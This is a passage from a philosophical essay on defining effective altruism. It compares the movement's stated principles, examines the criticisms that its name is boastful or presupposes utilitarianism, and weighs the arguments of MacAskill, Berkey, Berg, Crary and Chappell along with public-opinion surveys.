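MacAskill treats impartial welfarism as a working assumption, so someone doing effective altruism doesn't have to believe it. The ultimate aim is to do as much good as possible, whatever the good turns out to be. He thinks people can currently improve others' lives so much that the best ways of promoting wellbeing are broadly the best ways of promoting the good as a whole. If people in the community became convinced this was wrong, he would change CEA's definition to refer to "doing good" instead of benefiting others.

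This lets the donor who values a wetland for its own sake take part if she compares projects by their effects on wellbeing. She can also try to persuade the others that wetlands matter. Until she succeeds, protecting the wetland for its own sake is not effective altruism by MacAskill's definition, however carefully she chose the project, though by Toner's test she would already be taking part.

MacAskill explains why the welfarism is tentative, but not what would lead him to give up impartiality. Giving it up would be awkward, since impartiality is what excludes the white supremacist. It also excludes a far more ordinary person who thinks her compatriots' wellbeing counts somewhat more than foreigners'.

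### From guiding principles to core principles

In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote a new introduction for the movement's website and organised it around four values. He explained them in 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism*. Robinson adopted a different set of four for CEA in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (2024). The three lists deal with different parts of effective altruism:

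| | CEA, 2017 | Todd, 2022 | Robinson, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to do | Commitment to others | – | – |
| How to compare options | – | Prioritisation | Scope sensitivity, recognition of tradeoffs |
| Whose interests count | Partly under openness | Impartial altruism | Impartiality |
| How to form beliefs | Scientific mindset, openness | Open truth-seeking | Scout mindset |
| How to treat people | Integrity, collaborative spirit | Collaborative spirit | – |

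Scope sensitivity means caring about scale, so that saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten. A scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending your own ideas. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that money spent on one project is not available for another.

The 2017 list was largely about how members should behave, whereas the 2024 list is about how they should make decisions. Robinson considers integrity extremely important but left it out because other communities would embrace it too. That is a good reason if the list should identify what is special about effective altruism, but a worse one if it should also serve as a code of conduct, as the 2017 principles were meant to. The omission was also oddly timed, coming less than two years after the collapse of FTX. *Effective altruism in depth* now has Robinson's four principles, followed by a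 separate paragraph on honesty, integrity and compassion.

Todd, by contrast, wrote that effective altruism is not about "doing the most good", because this sounds like a duty to give away all one's money. He described it as two continuing projects, one to find "the best ways to help others" and one to act on the findings. Anyone who takes part counts, however little they give, so his version includes someone who gives a well-chosen $5 a month, whom the 2017 definition of the community excluded. MacAskill had avoided implying the same duty by specifying a given unit of resources, so the two agree in substance. But "the best ways" still implies maximizing, and the question at the top of the movement's home page is how we can "do the most good", the phrase Todd disliked.

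Robinson used "principles-first" to mean that CEA would promote the four principles above any particular cause. CEA considers how well applicants to its main conferences understand the principles, and it doesn't accept or reject posts on the EA Forum according to their cause. Robinson sees the value of effective altruism in asking how best to help others, and in the tools and principles that help people approach the question. This is Toner's position with the additions Wiblin asked for in 2014. Robinson found no consensus among longer-serving staff about what "principles-first" had meant before he arrived.

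The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) calls the four principles provisional. Its *Core EA principles* also lists ideas in which CEA is somewhat less confident. One is expected value, under which a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 5 for certain, because it saves 10 on average. Another is consequentialism, by which CEA means being mainly, but not only, concerned with outcomes when deciding how to help. This is milder than the moral theory of the same name.

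MacAskill's formal condition does not exclude the misanthrope, but scope sensitivity does, because if saving a thousand lives matters more than saving ten, then some worlds are better than others.

### Are the current definitions free of normative claims?

In May 2025 the movement's home page, *Find the best ways to help others*, described effective altruism under the headings "A philosophy" and "A movement". Further down, it listed four ideas that visitors probably already agreed with. The first was that when we are able to help someone in need, "we think that we should". This normative claim applies to anyone who is able to help, whether or not they have taken up a project. It is also older than CEA's definition. Giving What We Can's *Four Ideas You Already Agree With* (2016) already included it, and remarked that helping might sometimes "even be morally required". The movement had therefore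 kept an old appeal to duty alongside a definition without one, rather than drifting towards obligation after 2017.

By November 2026, the home page no longer had the two headings or the appeal. *Find the best ways to help others* now describes effective altruism as "both an ongoing research project and a global movement", which is close to MacAskill's two clauses.

*Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the same website, says that effective altruism "isn't a moral theory" and doesn't tell people what morality requires of them. But it does require two ethical views, that helping others matters and that doing more good is better than doing less if all else is equal. Neither is strictly a claim about what anyone ought to do. The donor can agree that buying bednets is better than giving to the hospital, and deny that she has a duty to do either.

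The two views still make effective altruism narrower than MacAskill intended, since he wrote that it is consistent with any moral view. An economist could be good at comparing health charities for a living without thinking that helping strangers matters. By MacAskill's definition she would be contributing to the intellectual project, but she would lack one of the views that the website treats as essential. Many people in the movement would probably agree with the website. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told a reporter at the October 2026 conference that effective altruism is "a values-based movement", according to eNCA.

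The principles also still use the word "should". *One movement, many journeys* explains scope sensitivity as the idea that differences in scale "should guide decisions about where to focus our efforts". This looks like the conditional duty that MacAskill left out. But we can also read it more modestly, as a rule for people who have already joined in, just as a chess teacher can tell her pupils that they should protect the king without implying that anyone ought to play chess.

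That reading does not fit the website's statement on rights. Its answer on utilitarianism says that effective altruism doesn't condone violating people's rights, even when doing so would have the best consequences. Rights limit what everyone may do, whether or not they have taken up effective altruism, so this is hard to read as a rule of the project. It is a separate moral position, which a strict utilitarian would reject.

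## Does the name flatter its users or presuppose utilitarianism?

Most people hear the name "effective altruism" long before they read a definition of it. Some find the name boastful, and others think it is a friendlier label for utilitarianism. These complaints are separate, since a name could have either fault without the other.

### What "-ist" does to the name

Toner advised against calling oneself an effective altruist because of how the phrase sounds. "Feminist" and "secularist" tell a listener what someone believes, but "effective" and "altruist" are ordinary English words, so "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a claim about the speaker's own success at doing good. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Toner paraphrased it as "I perform selfless acts in a manner that is successful". The label also leads people to ask how much they must donate to qualify, or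 how an effective altruist can justify spending money on anything beyond bare survival. Toner doubted that trying to answer such questions would be very useful.

The movement's name has a milder form of the same problem. Toner called it "slightly impudent", because effective altruism is only a ground-breaking idea if other altruism is ineffective. The name doesn't literally mean that, but people will infer it, especially those who do other kinds of altruistic work. Wiblin agreed that "effective altruist" was unintentionally self-aggrandising, but kept using it for lack of a better alternative.

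Toner suggested "aspiring effective altruist", "interested in Effective Altruism" and "member of the Effective Altruism movement". One commenter, who tried to keep "effective altruist" out of material for the general public, had occasionally used the "aspiring" version with journalists but found none of the others "sticky" enough. Other suggestions in the comments included "effectiveness-minded altruist", which is accurate but clumsy, and "do-bester", which has little to recommend it beyond being short. "Aspiring" removes the boast, but a nine-syllable label was unlikely to catch on in conversation. Members often call themselves "EAs" instead, as the philosopher Amy Berg (2018) notes in *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?* The abbreviation hides the boast only from people who don't know what it stands for.

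Vollmer (2021), in *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*, suggested "global priorities community" as a less ideological name for the whole movement, but conceded that renaming it would be costly and might no longer be feasible. He ran EA Funds, which pools donations for the movement's causes, and was thinking of renaming that too. Members are badly placed to judge how much damage the present name does, because the people it put off never joined.

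### Is the boast true?

The boast in the name "effective altruism" is easier to forgive if it is true. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) argues that some efforts do orders of magnitude more good than others at no greater cost. The head of Oxfam GB had objected that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the money for educating 100 children in South Sudan could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. These numbers are hypothetical, but if real gaps are anything like this size, "effective" describes a difference that donors ought to care about.

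However, this is a difference between charities, and the name applies it to people. A churchgoer who gives to a bednet charity at her vicar's request achieves as much per dollar as a member who chose the same charity after weeks of comparison. Another member may spend a year on a well-researched project that fails. By MacAskill's definition, that member was doing effective altruism, and the churchgoer probably wasn't, since she used no evidence to choose. The definition uses "effective" to describe what people are aiming at, although in ordinary English the word describes what they achieve.

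The word "effective" also affects where money goes. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, complains that rating groups act as "king-makers" among animal charities, raising up the organisations they call effective and helping to defund the ones they call ineffective or pushing them to change their missions. If the ratings are right, this is what they are for. But for an organisation that loses its funding, that loss is a more serious grievance than the impudence of the name.

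In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) instead accuses effective altruists of taking credit for other people's work. Scharpf is an economist who founded a social enterprise making menstrual pads from banana fibre in Rwanda. She points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruism existed, and won the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. The movement's early evaluators, she writes, relied heavily on their findings and repackaged them for technology donors. Measuring how much good each dollar does was already standard in her graduate course.

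Scharpf is right about where much of the evidence came from, and MacAskill gives her grounds to complain by writing that the movement "has pioneered" the approach of asking which uses of resources do the most good. Scharpf is less convincing when she treats effective altruism as a Silicon Valley habit, since philosophers in Oxford started it. Her account also leaves out farmed animals and AI safety, where members had no similar body of trials to repackage. Her argument supports the word "effective", because if economists can show that some programmes work much better than others, the distinction is real and the dispute is about who should get the credit for it.

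### Altruism without sacrifice

The word "altruism" is also a problem, because Toner's imagined listener hears a claim to selflessness, while MacAskill deliberately left sacrifice out of his definition. One can argue that altruism is about motive, so someone who helps others for their own sake is altruistic even if she sacrifices nothing. But most people probably expect some sacrifice as well, and would hesitate to call a billionaire altruistic for giving away an amount he'd never notice.

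The philosopher Brian Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, thinks this expectation is correct. He argues that a multi-millionaire who gives away 0.1 per cent of her income, all of it to very effective charities, cannot plausibly claim to be an effective altruist. He thinks well-off people must make significant sacrifices to qualify, though he doesn't say how large. He would judge people by whether they have built a serious commitment to the equal importance of everyone's interests into the way they live.

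Berkey's main argument starts from effective altruists' criticism of gifts to opera houses and rich universities, and of people who spend everything on luxuries. He asks what basis these criticisms have if nobody has an obligation to help. He also finds it odd to build a social movement around something its members regard as morally optional, and doubts that anyone in the civil rights movement saw their cause that way.

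Chappell offers a way to criticize a donor's choice without saying she had a duty to choose differently. Some acts that go beyond duty are still better than others, so one can tell the opera donor that her money would do more good elsewhere without blaming her for the gift. He allows that blame may be fair when a gift is egregiously wasteful. This account covers most of what effective altruists say about where to give, but it provides little basis for criticizing someone who gives nothing.

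Berg asks whether someone who gives $5 once to the Against Malaria Foundation is an effective altruist. She leaves this open because she thinks the movement could survive without a required level of giving, but not without its standard for choosing where to give. That seems right about the project, but the name implies sacrifice, so it fits the definition less well than it fits the many members who do give up a lot.

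### How the public reacts to the name

People in the movement argued about its name for years with almost no evidence about how outsiders react to it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, eventually ran some pilot experiments. The most relevant one randomly split about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group saw only names, such as "effective altruism", "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "longtermism" (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). Another saw only descriptions of what the names stand for, and the third saw both. Everyone rated what they saw on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

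Most names shown alone, including "effective altruism", scored well below their descriptions, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. People liked "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action" (a vague phrase included for comparison) about as much without an explanation as with one. But the advantage of "effective giving" over "effective altruism" disappeared once people knew what the terms meant. In a further study of about 1,200 UK adults, who saw names and descriptions together, the two scored about the same, slightly below AI safety and far above longtermism.

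"Effective giving" didn't do badly as a bare name, so the word "effective" probably isn't what irritates people. More likely, many people aren't sure what "effective altruism" refers to. Still, the experiments don't settle Toner's point, because nobody in them had to react to a person who says "I am an effective altruist". Each respondent also rated several items, which encourages comparisons that people wouldn't make if they saw only one name. Rethink Priorities itself warns against relying much on the results until larger studies replicate them.

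The studies do show that insiders' guesses are unreliable. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on the results, and four were wrong. For example, UK respondents preferred "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "effective altruism", when traders had expected the opposite.

Few Americans had an opinion of the name. In a survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After asking people to explain the term, they put real awareness at 1 to 2 per cent. Of those who knew it, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive and 20 to 28 per cent negative, and people who had also heard of FTX gave lower ratings. These percentages are rough, because a sample of this size would contain only about 55 to 110 people who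 knew the term. After reading a short description, 57 per cent of people who hadn't heard of it were positive, 36 per cent neutral and 7 per cent negative.

In his reply to the Trump administration, Singer refers to newer polling, citing an October 2026 article in The Economist for his statement that the movement "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. He gives no percentage, sample size or question. A majority would be in line with the 2025 survey, but the result depends heavily on how a pollster decides who is familiar. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* criticises a YouGov poll of 1,000 people that put familiarity at 22 per cent. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6 per cent were counted as having heard of it after strict checks. Without such checks, most of the people counted as familiar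 may be guessing from the name. Support for the tenets also doesn't show that people approve of the name.

### The utilitarian charge

Some critics tie effective altruism to utilitarianism more closely than others. MacAskill quotes the British political philosopher John Gray, who refers to "utilitarian effective altruists" and, by MacAskill's account, doesn't distinguish the two ideas at all. He also quotes Giles Fraser, a British priest and columnist, who says the movement's big idea is to encourage "a broadly utilitarian/rationalist approach to doing good". Fraser's charge is more modest, because someone can take a broadly utilitarian approach to charity without taking one to anything else.

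Crary writes that two Oxford philosophers first formulated effective altruism as an application of consequentialism, and that consequentialist ideas shape how GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and similar groups work. She is willing to set aside whether an individual effective altruist has to be a consequentialist, but she rejects as plainly false the claim that effective altruism is independent of any theoretical commitments.

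MacAskill replies that effective altruism differs from utilitarianism in three ways. It doesn't claim, as utilitarianism does, that you must always sacrifice your own interests when others would gain more. It also doesn't claim that you should always do good whatever the means, and MacAskill points to a strong norm in the community against reasoning that the ends justify the means. Finally, it doesn't equate the good with total wellbeing, so egalitarians can take part, and so can prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

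These contrasts answer Gray, but the ones about sacrifice and means hold simply because MacAskill's definition makes no claims about what anyone ought to do. It therefore contains no utilitarian obligations, but also no prohibition on theft. Side constraints like that one come from the guiding principles and from whatever morality people already have. The contrast about total wellbeing is more substantial, because it depends on what the definition includes.

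Surveys of the community give some support to Crary's point about practice. In the 2017 survey, 52.8 per cent of respondents said they leaned towards utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent towards another form of consequentialism. Another 5.2 per cent chose virtue ethics and 3.9 per cent deontology, while 25.5 per cent had no opinion or didn't know the terms. Among those who named a theory, about 88 per cent were consequentialists of some kind. Respondents selected themselves, and MacAskill later found that one of them had misunderstood utilitarianism. But Berkey cites another survey with similar results, 56 per cent utilitarian and 13 per cent other consequentialists, so the general picture is probably right.

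None of this makes consequentialism part of the definition, but it does affect choices the definition leaves open, such as how much weight to give to equality. Nearly nine in ten members who hold a moral theory hold the same kind, so their answer will usually win. The Centre for Effective Altruism also lists "consequentialism" among its secondary principles. It means something milder than the moral theory and says it wants to avoid "ends justify the means" reasoning, but using the theory's name makes it easier to mistake effective altruists for followers of the theory.

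### Two donors who reject utilitarianism

Suppose a woman believes in rights and promises. She would never steal to give to charity, she pays for her mother's care before helping strangers, and she would keep a promise even when breaking it would do a little more good. A utilitarian would object to each of these in at least some circumstances. But she also sets aside $5,500 a year for charity and wants that money to do as much good as possible for whoever needs it.

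Someone who counts everyone's interests equally when giving money away, but refuses to rob a rich neighbour to have more to give, fits MacAskill's definition completely. Berkey sees no inconsistency in her position. She could even hold a respectable moral theory, that of the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross, who believed in several independent duties, including keeping promises. Berg reads Ross's duty of beneficence as a duty to maximize the impartial good.

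Now suppose an American also has $5,500 to give and thinks an American's wellbeing matters more than a foreigner's. He reads the studies, compares costs, and picks the clinic that saves the most American lives per dollar. MacAskill's definition excludes him, and Berkey says that people like him are not effective altruists. Yet he may be a consequentialist who believes that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing for Americans.

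The definition depends on whether someone counts everyone equally when spending the charity budget, so it includes someone who rejects consequentialism and excludes someone who may accept it. The confusion arises partly because utilitarians count everyone equally, but many of their opponents do too.

The exclusion is also narrower than it looks. Suppose the man now decides that foreigners matter just as much, but that he has a special duty to fellow citizens, as a parent has to children. He gives $3,000 to the clinic to meet that duty and looks for the best use of the other $2,500 anywhere in the world. Chappell describes a similar conciliatory view, on which people meet their special obligations before pursuing effective altruism. CEA's wording also allows this, since its principle of impartiality covers only the resources that people "choose to devote to altruism". Berkey would add that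 the impartial part of the budget mustn't be trivial.

### How big is the tent?

Berg asks whether the movement could include the patriot. In what she calls the little tent, a gift is effective if it does the most for the impartial good, while in the big tent it only has to do the most for the donor's own values. She tests the big tent on a series of donors. Anne supports reproductive care for very poor women abroad, because the cause matters to her as a woman. Beatriz supports it for Americans. Chuck supports it in his own wealthy community, where care is already good, because his sister works for the charity.

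Each of them picks a charity that serves their values well, so a big-tent movement has to approve of all three. It can still exclude Dahlia, who wants people to suffer, and Evelyn, who donates on impulse after an upsetting news story. But anyone who excludes Chuck for neglecting people in greater need must also exclude Beatriz, and perhaps even Anne, which is the little-tent position. Berg concludes that a big-tent movement would do little more than encourage people to give however they like, so long as they do it competently.

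Berg also considers a medium tent, where everyone aims at the impartial good but people disagree about what it includes. Her example is Francis, who thinks we have moral obligations only to humans and funds famine relief that supplies factory-farmed meat. She thinks the same problem of where to draw the line arises here. However, MacAskill's definition is a medium tent, since it allows different views about equality and about how to weigh the wellbeing of different creatures. Its boundaries may be unclear, but it excludes Beatriz and Chuck, whom Berg's big tent cannot exclude.

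Even the little tent has room for some people who reject consequentialism, so Berg thinks the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg was wrong, though not very wrong, to say that effective altruism just is consequentialism. The tent still excludes many non-consequentialists, because they don't accept that a charity budget should go wherever it does the most good. They believe that helping others is tied to one's own projects and attachments, and that giving to a cause because it is yours is a perfectly good way to be generous. They can believe this without thinking that foreigners matter less.

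Chappell describes the philosophy behind effective altruism as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". He means that promoting the general welfare should be one of a person's central projects, alongside her other duties and projects. Berg's excluded donors would still find part of this controversial. Chappell's "should" also goes further than MacAskill's definition, though not as far as Berkey, who thinks the well-off have an obligation.

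Crary would object before anyone asks whose good counts or how much to give, because she thinks talk of doing the "most good" is confused. In a later essay, she and two co-authors argue that effective altruists' methods can't deal with long-standing structural injustice, because such harms can't be quantified. Chappell answers that estimates of these harms would be rough, but so are effective altruists' estimates of how bad human extinction would be. He adds that if critics think fighting injustice is the better bet, effective altruist principles already imply that people should do it.

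This is a good reply to anyone who thinks injustice is merely hard to measure, but not to someone who denies that ending an injustice and preventing malaria can be compared on a single scale. Calling one the better bet already assumes such a scale. MacAskill's definition assumes it too, at least for the choices a donor has to make. Utilitarians share that assumption, but so does the woman who keeps her promises and then asks where her $5,500 would do the most good.
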